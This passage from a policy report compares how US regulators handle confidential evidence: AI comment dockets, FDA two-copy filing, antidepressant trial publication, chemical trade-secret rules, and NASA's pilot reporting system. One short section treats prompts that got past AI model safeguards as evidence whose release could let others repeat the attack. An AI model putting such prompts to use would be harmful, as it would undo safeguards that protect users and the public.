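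Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour, in which associations might do some of the citing for their members. This explanation fits the legal citations better than the research citations, since associations and businesses cited research at about the same rate.

Companies may also make technical arguments without citing anyone. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies from 2016 to 2026, on all subjects, not just AI. They used AI models to extract the claims in the comments and label the main concern behind each one. Industry had the highest share of scientific and technical claims, at 14.7%, compared with 13.6% for expert organisations. If AI companies write the same way, their comments could be fairly technical even when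 they cite few sources.

These explanations can all be true of the same company, and citation counts cannot separate them.

### Whether comments give companies control

Tran and colleagues also used their results to examine Wagner's theory of information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. They found little support for the idea that companies can do this through comments alone. Businesses did not cite formal literature more often than other organisations, nor did they supply more technical information by the researchers' measures. The researchers see a greater risk in the few organisations, of several kinds, that repeatedly put forward their own work.

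The researchers describe businesses as "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow officials' choices, and civil society groups as "honest brokers", who use it to broaden them. The data do not fully support these labels, because the researchers did not record which policies each comment supported. A civil society group could, for example, cite 50 varied sources that all favour the same rule.

Their results also leave much of Wagner's theory untested. Volume is central to the theory, but the regression compares comments of equal length, which removes the effect of one group writing more than another. The study also excluded extra attachments, and a company can overwhelm officials with its own engineering detail without citing anything.

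Spangher and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their data, 63% of industry's claims were mainly about economics and 67% of law firms' claims were mainly about law. They argue that agencies must address both kinds of argument and that this confirms Wagner's account. But a company can write about costs without overwhelming officials or other groups. Neither team measured how much officials could read, or whether other groups gave up because the file was too large.

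### What agencies do with comments

Spangher and colleagues report that about 30% of comments show specialised knowledge, for example by addressing a particular provision or citing a statute. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Individuals wrote about 7.7 million of the roughly 8.3 million comments in their breakdown by group, and fewer than one in ten of the individuals' comments were technical. Even if all the remaining comments were technical, technical comments would make up only about 17% of the total. The 30% may be an average across groups or agencies. Either way, a commenter can know a great deal about a rule without having private data.

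They also measured how often agencies adopt commenters' wording, using 1,000 pairs that each matched a comment with a provision the agency had changed or added after its proposal. For changed provisions, the final rule used the comment's wording in 10.8% of pairs and addressed its concern with different wording in another 11.8%. For added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. In one case, a commenter told the Federal Aviation Administration that a proposed restricted area would be in use fewer than 36 days a year. The final rule limited its use to 36 days.

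A human reviewer confirmed 80% of the cases the AI model had labelled as direct adoption, and found shared wording in most of a small set of cases with other labels. The true rate of direct adoption for these pairs could therefore be higher. It would be much lower for comments in general, because the sample contained only comments the researchers had already matched to a provision that changed.

That difference in sampling helps to explain a gloomier finding in Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026). As Tran and colleagues summarise it, the paper examined 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies made no related change to the binding text in roughly two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will survive a lawsuit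 while keeping their freedom to decide. A citation in a final rule is therefore weak evidence that the comment changed it. Officials may also have considered comments they didn't cite, although Aaronson criticised NTIA for so rarely mentioning the comments it received.

Agencies also revise rules for reasons that never appear in the comments. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) matched comments in 36 EPA rulemakings to individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 proposed obligations, yet the agency revised about half of the 12,243. White House review, lawsuits, reconsideration within the agency and evidence that a company supplied privately could all produce such changes. Fan and Yao could not distinguish among these causes, and they may have missed some relevant comments because they recovered text from only a sample of attachments.

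All three studies cover binding rules, so they are a poor guide to most of the AI dockets. Spangher and colleagues have only two proposed rules from NTIA in their data, and they matched none of the comments NTIA received to a final rule. Only 43% of the comments NIST received had usable text, partly because some were only an attachment.

The AI Action Plan is a rare case in which comments on AI can be compared with a finished policy. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software to identify the topics in the public responses and the plan. Individuals wrote mostly about how AI would affect people's lives, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The plan mainly matched the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

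If businesses cited as little in their comments for the plan as they did across the 40 dockets, their priorities appeared in it without many citations behind them. But the overlap between their priorities and the plan is weak evidence that their comments influenced it. President Trump had ordered a plan to strengthen American leadership in AI before anyone commented, and companies may have wanted what the administration already favoured.

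### A study that would measure withholding

A better study would count test results and incidents instead of citations. Researchers would apply the same-author comparison to every company that commented, and include what each company published in the year after the deadline. Tran and colleagues have already done part of this work by matching organisations to their websites and their employees' papers to find self-citations. Researchers would also need to read every attachment and find out when the company ran each test.

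Suppose researchers find 20 relevant tests that a developer had finished by the comment deadline. The developer described or linked to five in its comment, had already published six elsewhere, and published the other nine during the following year. At least 45% of its relevant results were then private when it commented, and any tests it never published would raise that share. Researchers would also have to ask the agency, and other agencies that test AI models, whether they had seen the nine results in confidence. Two people should classify each result independently, as Fan and Yao did when they checked their software's labels.

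To find out whether the posting rule caused the withholding, an agency could invite about 120 startups and other AI businesses to answer the same RFI and randomly assign half to receive the usual instruction to leave secrets out. The other half could use two-copy filing.

If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second filed unpublished results, the confidential option would have tripled the rate. With 60 firms in each group, the agency would have a roughly 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. A third group of 60 could receive use protection along with the confidential option, to test whether firms are more afraid of publication or of the agency.

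There are too few frontier developers for such an experiment. An agency could instead collect their public comments as usual, then invite the same companies to send confidential supplements on the same questions. Each company would date its results, and the agency would count only those that existed by the first deadline. Officials could not announce the second round in advance, because companies would then have a reason to save their evidence for it. For the same reason, the method would probably work only once.

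## Drug and device regulation: a confidential copy and a public copy

The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, already accepts two-copy filing, including in dockets about AI. It also receives much unpublished evidence separately, because companies that want to sell a new drug must submit trial results.

### How two-copy filing works

In January 2025, the FDA asked for comments on draft guidance about AI models that companies use to produce evidence on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The agency proposed a method for judging whether to trust such a model for a particular job and asked how well the method matched industry's experience. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) contains the filing instructions.

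Electronic comments get no protection. The FDA posts whatever arrives through Regulations.gov unchanged, including attachments, and holds the commenter solely responsible for any secrets in it. A company that wants confidentiality has to use paper:

1. It prepares two copies of its comment, both carrying the docket number, FDA-2024-D-4689.
2. It leaves the confidential material in the first copy and adds the heading "THIS DOCUMENT CONTAINS CONFIDENTIAL INFORMATION".
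3. It blacks out that material in the second copy.
4. It mails or delivers both copies to the FDA's Dockets Management Staff in Rockville, Maryland.

FDA officials read the full copy when they consider comments. The public can read the redacted copy on Regulations.gov or at the dockets office. Commenters can also keep their names off the public copy by giving them only on a cover sheet marked confidential, which might help an employee who fears losing their job.

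Suppose a company used an AI model to predict which patients would react badly to a drug, and the model missed 7% of them when it was used in different hospitals. In the public copy, the company might state only that the model became less reliable in a new setting. In the full copy for officials, it could add the 7% figure, the hospitals and the cause. Outsiders would learn that this kind of failure happens, but not how bad it was.

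The FDA promises to disclose information marked confidential only as its regulations and other law allow, so marking a passage does not guarantee that it stays secret. Someone could still request the full copy under FOIA, and the company would then depend on Exemption 4 to keep the marked passages from being released. The instructions also do not restrict how the information may be used.

The agency adopted these standard instructions in 2015, when it began posting comments from individual consumers online. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2015), FDA staff used to check every comment for obvious confidential information, but the volume of comments and the move to a government-wide website had made this impractical. The FDA left the sorting to commenters, as NTIA and NIST later did, but unlike them it still receives the material that commenters black out. Its staff probably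 need to examine the redactions closely only when someone asks for the full copy.

The draft guidance, like an RFI, was not a binding rule. NIST refused confidential comments on AI agents a year later, even though another federal agency had accepted confidential comments in a similar kind of docket.

### Whether commenters use the option

The FDA's notice on AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, contains the same instructions. The agency does not appear to have published figures on how often commenters file two copies, either for these two dockets or for its dockets in general. In 2015, it predicted that a comment would need to include private, personal or confidential information "only in exceptional instances". This prediction covered medical details and home addresses as well as business secrets.

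Researchers could count the redacted comments themselves, because the FDA posts the redacted copies and the blacked-out passages are visible. They could also see which kinds of companies used the option and roughly how much text they withheld. Without a count, we know from the FDA's instructions that it is willing to read confidential comments on AI, but we don't know whether companies trust it enough to send them.

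Having to file on paper may discourage some commenters. Printing and postage cost almost nothing compared with legal review, but a small company filling in the online form could easily overlook the option to file on paper.

Drug companies have other ways to reach officials, so a low count would not mean that officials lacked private evidence. In the 2025 notice, the FDA encouraged companies to contact it early if they were unsure whether the guidance covered their use of AI. It also pointed them to a meeting programme on new technology for monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale.

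### Evidence that companies have to submit

The FDA based its draft guidance partly on more than 800 comments about two discussion papers it had published in 2023, and partly on its experience reviewing product submissions that involved AI. The agency reported over 300 of these submissions in the notice and more than 500 since 2016 in its announcement of the guidance, without explaining the difference. On either count, the officials who wrote the guidance had seen AI used in hundreds of submissions. Many of these were probably confidential, so someone who read only the public comments would underestimate how much the officials knew.

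A company cannot sell a new drug without FDA approval, and it must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in support of its application. In the trial's protocol, the company specifies in advance which result is the main one and how it will analyse it. After the trial, it must report the results using those methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves. The company therefore cannot wait for the results and then pick the most favourable outcome to show the agency.

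The FDA keeps much of this material confidential. Its regulations have long barred it from disclosing even that an unapproved application exists, unless the company has already made that public. Once it approves a drug, it releases redacted versions of its reviews.

Some evidence stays with the company even under this system. After a drug goes on sale, companies monitor its side effects. They generally keep certain records of their monitoring procedures and show them to the FDA only on request, for instance during an inspection, so agency officials may never read them.

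### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

Researchers have used the FDA's files to measure how far a public record can differ from a regulator's. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) examined 74 studies, with 12,564 patients in total, of 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. They took the FDA's judgment of each study from the agency's reviews, then searched medical journals for a matching article. Where they found none, they asked the manufacturer whether it had published the results.

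| FDA's verdict | Studies | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA judged 51% of the studies positive, but 94% of the studies published in journals appeared positive. The unpublished studies were about as large as the published ones, so size does not explain why they were not published.

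Eleven studies were published as positive even though the FDA had judged them negative or questionable. In each, the drug had shown no statistically significant benefit on the main outcome chosen in advance, and the article highlighted a more favourable result. Nine of the articles left out the main outcome.

Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, which measure the difference in outcomes between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, relative to how much outcomes vary among patients. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, so the published record exaggerated the benefit by about a third. The drugs still did better than placebo on average in the FDA's data.

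This supports the case for giving regulators confidential evidence, since FDA officials could see the failed trials when they decided whether to approve the drugs. But they could see them because companies had to register trials and name the main outcome beforehand. Two-copy filing alone would not give an AI agency the same information. A developer that had run ten safety tests could describe the five with the best results in a confidential comment, and officials would have no list showing that five were missing.

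The study also shows the risk of leaving the evidence only with the regulator. Doctors chose treatments, and patients took them, based on a literature that made the drugs look better than they were. The oldest of these drugs had been approved about 20 years before the paper appeared. Turner and colleagues did not measure how many patients this harmed.

Secrecy was only part of the problem, since anyone with enough patience could have made the comparison earlier. The team found the FDA's reviews of the four newer drugs on the agency's website and got the reviews of the eight older ones from colleagues who had obtained them under FOIA. The researchers also could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies to journals or journals had rejected them. Congress has since made it harder to hide results with a 2007 law that requires companies to post the results of many trials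 in a public registry.

### The argument over publishing more

In *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, law professors Morten and Kapczynski (2021) argue that the FDA should publish all its safety and efficacy data on drugs and vaccines without waiting for requests. They write that the agency holds an enormous amount of this data but "currently releases only a trickle" to researchers, doctors and patients. They say that secrecy can be deadly and that FOIA is not enough to solve the problem. In their view, the FDA could make the change without a new law while protecting patients' privacy and legitimate trade secrets.

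*Transparency of Regulatory Data across the European Medicines Agency, Health Canada, and the FDA* (Egilman, Kapczynski and colleagues, 2021) cites gabapentin (Neurontin) and rofecoxib (Vioxx) as notable examples of the dangers of confidentiality. Merck withdrew rofecoxib, a painkiller, in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

Industry's main reply is that publication lets competitors profit from trials they did not pay for. A company may spend years and a lot of money learning that a dose is too weak or that a trial measured the wrong outcome. If the FDA publishes those findings, a rival can avoid the same mistake. Companies that expect this have less reason to run trials, and there may be fewer new drugs as a result.

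Morten and Kapczynski believe that publication would maintain or even improve the incentive to innovate. Both sides are describing the same effect, in which a rival that avoids a failed design saves money and spares patients from enrolling in a trial that was likely to fail. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how many trials companies would abandon if they expected to share the results, and neither side has shown how many that would be.

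The strength of the reply depends on whether the drug has been approved. Turner and colleagues used data on approved drugs, whose makers had already won the right to sell them. A company whose application is still pending has earned nothing from its trials and has more to lose from disclosure. The FDA's decision to publish letters about unapproved drugs brought the dispute to a head.

### Rejection letters in 2025 and 2026

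When the FDA decides not to approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the reasons. For decades it left companies to describe these letters to the public. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. *An Incomplete Response*, an October 2026 column in Life Science Leader, reports that the releases reflected 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, or 14%. The FDA reports that when it had called for a new trial, companies left that out about 40% of the time. As with the antidepressants, researchers could measure the omissions because the regulator had a complete record.

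In July 2025, the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters in a single database. The release changed little, since all the letters were about drugs the agency had later approved and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). On September 4, the agency released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) called this a significant change because the public had never had access to such letters before.

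Companies had written their applications under rules that promised confidentiality. A law firm warned in an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, that drugmakers must now assume that what they tell the FDA may become public. Drugmakers who assume this may be less frank in meetings and when answering officials' questions, but they still have to submit their trials to get a drug approved. An AI company filing a voluntary comment has no such requirement, so a similar policy change could lead it to stop sending confidential evidence altogether.

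*CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) describes a petition that the law firm Covington & Burling filed with the FDA on April 20, 2026, on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The firm argued that releasing the letters broke federal law, helped competitors find shortcuts and could stifle innovation by bringing bad publicity to drugs that still had a chance of approval. Of 127 letters about unapproved drugs, it counted at least 36 about applications that had not previously been public. It said the FDA had left highly sensitive, detailed clinical information in four of the letters.

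These figures are good evidence that the FDA disclosed things it had previously kept secret, but not that any company cancelled a trial as a result. The firm wanted the releases to stop, but its minimum request was the fairly modest one that the FDA, before publishing a letter, give the company the same notice and chance to object that companies get under FOIA. The company could then sue to stop the release, although Dickos and Butler point out that it could hardly use a public lawsuit to hide the existence of its application.

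The FDA paused the releases in April. In early July it confirmed the pause and planned to propose a rule in October that would give the releases a firmer legal basis, according to BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026). Fierce Biotech (2026) reported that the agency had posted 14 more letters within days. On October 2, the FDA wrote in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* that it intended to "maximize disclosure" while protecting intellectual property. By November 12, it appeared to have paused the releases again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026). It does not appear to have published the proposed rule by then.

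*Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Science in the Public Interest, calls for the agency to go further and publicly acknowledge new marketing applications and experimental products, which would make it easier to correct false claims about drugs under review.

Redaction work may limit publication as much as companies' objections do. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, considered publishing the letters but decided against it. He later said the obstacle was the staff needed to redact them, never industry's objections, according to Life Science Leader. The FDA writes these letters itself and mixes its own reasoning with the company's data, so its staff must find the secrets in each one. When a company files two copies of a document, it does that work before the document reaches the agency.

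## Chemical regulation: what happens when secrecy claims go unchecked

Since Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976, chemical companies have decided how much to black out in their filings with the EPA, and for decades the agency rarely checked those decisions. EPA officials could at least read what companies sent them, whereas NTIA and NIST never saw what AI developers left out of their comments. But the secrecy claims kept the information from many other people who could have used it.

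### Claiming secrecy under the 1976 law

A company that wants to make a new chemical must send the EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts. Under the original law, it could mark some or all of the notice as confidential business information (CBI), often by ticking a box. To overturn a claim, officials had to ask the company for its reasons, assess them, persuade the agency's lawyers to issue a denial and then wait 30 days in case the company sued. A company faced no penalty for a false claim, but an EPA employee who wrongly disclosed CBI could face criminal charges.

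GAO reported in 2005 that about 95% of premanufacture notices contained information the company claimed as confidential. The EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of the challenged claims. These figures don't show how many claims were unjustified, because the 95% includes notices with a single small redaction and officials chose to challenge claims that already looked doubtful.

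A 1992 study that the EPA commissioned from Hampshire Research Associates covered the agency's review of 351 health and safety studies from chemical companies between September 1990 and May 1991. The EPA challenged the secrecy claims in 77 of them, or 22%, and in every case the company amended its claim, according to GAO's 1994 report *Toxic Substances Control Act*. Richard Denison writes that the EPA challenged every claim in the submissions it examined, in *Worse than we thought*, a 2010 article for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a group that campaigned for tighter rules. If Denison is right, only those 77 studies carried claims, and all of the claims were amended. Some of the information may still have been legitimately secret, because a company could amend a claim by narrowing it.

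One company reported that a chemical might pose a substantial risk but kept its own name and the chemical's name secret. It told the EPA that it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern" while it did more research. Another company claimed confidentiality for details in a draft study of workers' exposure, although it had already given the study to the workers' union.

### Why the claims multiplied

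Until 1982, companies had to justify claims of confidential business information (CBI) for new chemicals. About 70% of premanufacture notices from 1979 to 1982 claimed the chemical's identity as CBI. After the EPA dropped the requirement, the share rose to 92% by 1990. CBI claims also became more common in reports of substantial risk, rising from 15–18% of reports in the mid-1980s to 48% in 1990. As Denison describes it, the requirement applied only to new chemicals, so dropping it cannot easily explain this second increase. Companies had probably also learned that the EPA would accept almost any claim.

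Trade secret claims were rare under a 1986 law on toxic emissions. Factories filed more than 70,000 reports under it in 1988 and made only 23 claims, or about 0.03%. They could keep only a chemical's identity secret. They had to justify each claim immediately and get a senior official's signature, and they faced penalties for false claims. Under TSCA, companies claimed secrecy for half or more of everything they submitted. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the rules, since information about a product still in development is more sensitive than information about waste from an existing plant. But GAO noted that companies were far more likely to claim secrecy under TSCA even for nearly identical data.

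### Who went without the data

States, local governments, unions, environmental groups and independent scientists generally could not see information that companies had claimed as confidential business information (CBI). Doctors treating exposed patients gained a specific right to see it only in 2016.

A study in Illinois showed how states could use the confidential TSCA data they were missing. With the cooperation of the EPA and chemical companies, state regulators used the toxicity data to identify highly toxic substances that emergency plans for local facilities should cover. They also found companies that had apparently given the EPA information but had not given it to the state, though state rules required it. Scientists outside government could have used the confidential data to check the EPA's predictions of new chemicals' toxicity.

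The secrecy also limited what officials elsewhere in the government knew, so a safety finding could fail to reach those who needed it. The EPA guarded CBI as strictly as national security information classified "secret". Staff had to discuss it in secure areas, lock up their meeting notes and erase their computers' memory afterwards. GAO found that most other EPA offices were unfamiliar with the data, and that those that knew about it avoided using it because of the security clearances and handling rules.

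EPA officials told GAO in 2005 that states had not pressed hard for access to confidential data and might no longer consider it a priority, though the agency had not fully analysed the question. Low demand is weak evidence that the data was of little use, because the EPA also kept secret which information companies had claimed as confidential, and state officials could hardly ask for studies they did not know existed.

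Some of the most useful evidence did not exist, because TSCA did not require companies to test a new chemical before filing. By Denison's count, 85% of premanufacture notices contained no health data, and the EPA instead estimated toxicity from similar molecules. It reviewed one chemical this way and imposed no controls because it expected little exposure. In 1991, a second manufacturer sent a notice for the same chemical with test results. The first had supplied none, although confidential treatment was available to both companies. The tests showed that the chemical's vapour pressure was 100 times higher than the EPA had predicted, so people could inhale much more of it, and the agency proposed restrictions.

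### The 2016 reform

Congress rewrote the secrecy rules in the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which became law on June 22, 2016. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, sets out the following process:

1. **Filing.** The company claims confidentiality when it submits the information. It must state that it has protected the secret, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that rivals could not easily discover the secret by reverse engineering. It must also give supporting reasons, and an authorised official certifies that they are true. If the chemical's identity is secret, the company supplies a generic name that describes its structure as specifically as possible.
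2. **Review.** The EPA has 90 days to approve or deny the claim. It must review every claim for the identity of a chemical already on the market and at least a quarter of most other claims.
3. **Expiry.** Protection ends after ten years unless the company shows that it still needs secrecy. It can renew the claim any number of times.

The statement about competitive harm resembles the test that the Supreme Court dropped from Exemption 4 in 2019, so a chemical company must justify secrecy more fully than most businesses do. But companies don't have to give reasons for keeping several kinds of information secret, including manufacturing processes, the full composition of mixtures, customers' names and production volumes. These claims are also exempt from routine review and automatic expiry. The same exemptions apply to a chemical's identity if the company claims it as confidential before the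 product goes on sale.

The law also lets more people see the data while it remains secret. State, local and tribal governments can obtain it to administer or enforce a law if they agree to keep the data confidential. A treating doctor or nurse can obtain it by explaining in writing why a patient's care requires it and signing a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency, medical staff, poison control centres, firefighters and police officers can get the data and complete any paperwork later. Medical staff may tell patients what they need to know for their treatment. Workers, unions and independent researchers gained no similar right and still depend on what the EPA publishes.

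### Reviews and expiry since 2016

The EPA now rules on far more claims than it did before the reform. The table compares an archived EPA count from January 2021 with figures through April 1, 2025, from the agency's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. In August 2021, the agency changed how it counted filings that cover several chemicals, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

| Final decision | January 2021 | April 2025 |
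|---|---|---|
| All reviewed claims approved | 882 (56%) | 6,483 (61%) |
| All reviewed claims denied | 602 (38%) | 3,042 (28%) |
| Some approved, some denied | 97 (6%) | 1,168 (11%) |
| Total cases decided | 1,581 | 10,693 |

By 2025, the EPA had denied at least part of the secrecy claim in 39% of the cases it decided. This is strong evidence that companies still claim more secrecy than the law allows, although the figure probably includes some cases where the company had a real secret but failed to justify its claim properly.

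The agency also listed 17,364 cases as still under review, more than it had decided in almost nine years. The exact backlog is uncertain because the categories do not add up to the stated total of 25,027 cases subject to review. Some of the delay came from computer problems. In 2024, the EPA completed its initial review of identity claims for 1,395 chemicals but sent companies only 254 final decisions. A claim remains in effect if the EPA misses the 90-day deadline, so a company with a weak claim benefits from the delay.

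The first ten-year claims began to expire on June 22, 2026. In April, EPA (2026) published a list of claims due to expire by the end of July and promised to update it monthly. A company must request an extension at least 30 days before its claim expires, or it loses protection without further notice. According to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), officials must review every request rather than only a quarter of them, and the information stays secret if they are late. For most information other than a chemical's identity, the company can rely on its original reasons. If most companies renew and the backlog continues, expiry may release little except information that companies no longer care to protect.

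The EPA issued a rule in December 2024 requiring companies to report certain health and safety data, but has delayed the reporting until May 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*.

### Whether a health finding can be a trade secret

TSCA's secrecy protections have never covered health and safety studies in general, though a company can withhold details that would reveal how it makes a chemical or the proportions of a mixture. The dispute has been over what else in a study a company may withhold, especially the chemical's name.

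McGarity and Shapiro (1980), in *The Trade Secret Status of Health and Safety Testing Information*, wanted Congress to make all health and safety test data public, whether for drugs, pesticides or other chemicals. *Trade Secrets and Disclosure*, a summary published the same year in the American Enterprise Institute's magazine *Regulation*, gives their reasons. Outside scientists could check the regulators' conclusions, consumers could judge the risks for themselves, and companies would not have to repeat tests, some of which were on people. Courts had taken a broad definition of trade secrets from disputes between private businesses. McGarity and Shapiro thought that definition unsuitable for deciding what the public could know about a product's dangers.

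They accepted that publication could help a competitor win approval for an identical product without paying for any tests. They proposed publishing the data but forbidding the agency to rely on it when approving a competitor's product for a fixed period. During that time, anyone could read the study, but a rival would have to run its own tests or wait. The rule would not stop the rival from using the data to seek approval abroad, and it would offer no protection in an industry where products need no approval.

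The chemical industry replies that a study can reveal business information as well as its results. In *TSCA Protects Confidential Chemical Identities In Health and Safety Studies From Disclosure*, Duvall and Franz (2012) argue that naming a chemical can show competitors that it is commercially valuable or that a company uses it in a particular process. The risk is greatest for substances used up or removed during manufacturing, which a rival might not detect in the finished product. Small firms often combine existing chemicals in new ways that they cannot patent, so publishing the ingredients could give away their main asset. Franz worked for the American Chemistry Council, an industry association.

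Duvall and Franz did not object to publishing the health effects. They proposed replacing secret chemical names with generic ones, requiring companies to justify secrecy claims when they file them, and making companies renew old claims. Congress adopted versions of all three in 2016. It also told the EPA to give each secret chemical a unique identifier, which lets readers link studies of the same chemical without learning its name.

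A later case, *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), concerned how much of a study document companies could withhold. EDF argued that a "health and safety study" meant the whole document, but the D.C. Circuit limited the term to the evaluation of a chemical's effects and the data behind it. A company can therefore withhold its name, its marketing plans and the identity of a laboratory it owns. EDF warned that this would make it harder to judge a study's reliability. For example, a reader who doesn't know that the manufacturer owned the laboratory cannot allow for the conflict of interest. The court also held that the EPA may publish most unprotected information but generally need not, so a finding can remain unpublished even after the claim to secrecy fails.

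### Which AI evidence resembles a health study

TSCA does not cover AI models, and none of these writers or judges discussed them. By analogy, though, the distinction between a chemical's effects and its formula would sort much of the evidence missing from AI dockets:

| AI evidence | Closest chemical equivalent | Treatment under similar rules |
|---|---|---|
| How often a model's safeguards fail in tests | A measured toxic effect | Open to publication |
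| Number of attempts and scoring method | Data and methods behind a health study | Open to publication |
| Training method | Manufacturing process | Secret |
| Proportions of each source in the training data | Proportions of a mixture | Secret |
| Design of an unreleased model | Chemical identity before sale | Secret |

Suppose a lab finds that a model gives dangerous advice in 9% of tests and that a new training method cuts this to 2%. Both percentages describe the model's effects, and if they were published, rivals would learn only that an improvement is possible. The steps of the training method are more like a chemical formula. Detailed results could still reveal the method if they showed the failure rate after each step, just as a health study can reveal a valuable ingredient.

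The analogy to chemical regulation works badly for the prompts that got past the safeguards. They are part of the data behind the failure rate, so rules like TSCA's would allow their publication. But someone could use them to repeat the attack, a danger unrelated to competition between companies.

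## Aviation and automated cars: confidential reports and redacted reports

Drug and chemical regulators mostly receive test results. Regulators of aircraft and cars also need to learn what goes wrong in daily use. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA and gain some protection from punishment. Companies that make automated driving technology must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), though they can ask it to keep parts of the reports from the public.

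### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines incident that October had foreshadowed the accident. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United kept what it had learned within the company. Linda Connell, who ran NASA's reporting programme, gave a different account, reported by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. She said the airline had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which "didn't know what to do with the information".

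The FAA set up its own reporting programme in May 1975 but had received no reports after six months. The pilots' union told the agency that if it wanted a working system, "you cannot be the recipient of the information", and proposed NASA instead. The FAA agreed. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the agency recognised that its "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA began taking reports in April 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which Princeton researchers later recommended as a model for AI agents.

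Anyone who works in aviation can file a report, including controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Two NASA analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and address and returns it as proof of filing. It deletes its own copy of those details, adds selected reports, without names, to a public database, and destroys the originals. No court can order NASA to release a name it has destroyed, whereas Exemption 4 protects a secret only as long as a court agrees that it applies.

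By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. One alert that year concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, near a navigation beacon called Gipper. The FAA found that one of its published charts and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the loop, so an aircraft might have turned the opposite way from what a controller expected. The FAA said it expected to correct the charts by October 5. NASA cannot order such a correction, so it relies on the FAA, airports and others to act on its alerts.

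### What the reporter gains

Secrecy alone would not help a pilot whose mistake also appeared on a controller's radar, because the FAA could open a case without the report. The FAA therefore adds use protection. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct that shows a lack of competence.
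- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement case during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have done.

The pilot proves the last point with the dated strip. A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the reports themselves for enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

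Critics of such schemes worry that immunity shields people who keep making the same mistake. The five-year condition limits this, since a pilot who has used the waiver once will usually have a finding on record and cannot use it again soon. But the condition counts only violations that the FAA has pursued. A pilot could report ten dangerous landings that nobody else noticed and keep a clean record. Removing names encourages people to report, but it also makes a dangerous pilot harder to find, because NASA can no longer tell that one person wrote all ten reports.

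### Airline programmes under Part 193

Airlines run their own voluntary programmes in cooperation with the FAA. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report safety problems under an FAA-accepted scheme. In a flight-data programme, the airline analyses recordings from routine flights to find patterns such as approaches flown too fast. Both can give a federal agency sensitive records, which anyone could then request under FOIA.

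Congress passed a statute that lets the FAA withhold safety and security information people provide voluntarily. FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) implemented the statute by adopting 14 CFR Part 193. Before it can protect a type of information under this rule, the FAA must find that the information qualifies and issue an order designating it. The agency explains in its order on flight data, FAA's *8000.81 CHG 1*, that it will not release designated information under FOIA or other laws, apart from stated exceptions.

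The FAA's *Order 8000.82* (2003) designated Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) reports as protected from public disclosure. It excluded reports involving possible crimes or substance abuse, and it required any other government agency seeking the information to promise in writing to follow the same rules. The FAA expanded the designation in its *Amended Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information* (2023).

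Unlike Exemption 4, Part 193 can protect a safety report that has no commercial value, which would matter to an academic who found a flaw in an AI model. But the FAA needed an act of Congress to offer this protection, and Part 193 governs only disclosure, so it does not by itself waive any penalty.

### Whether protection increases reporting

The best before-and-after evidence is that the FAA's first programme received no reports in six months, whereas NASA's received about 400 a month in its early days. Pilots were flying much the same aircraft in the same airspace, so the new arrangement probably explains at least part of the increase.

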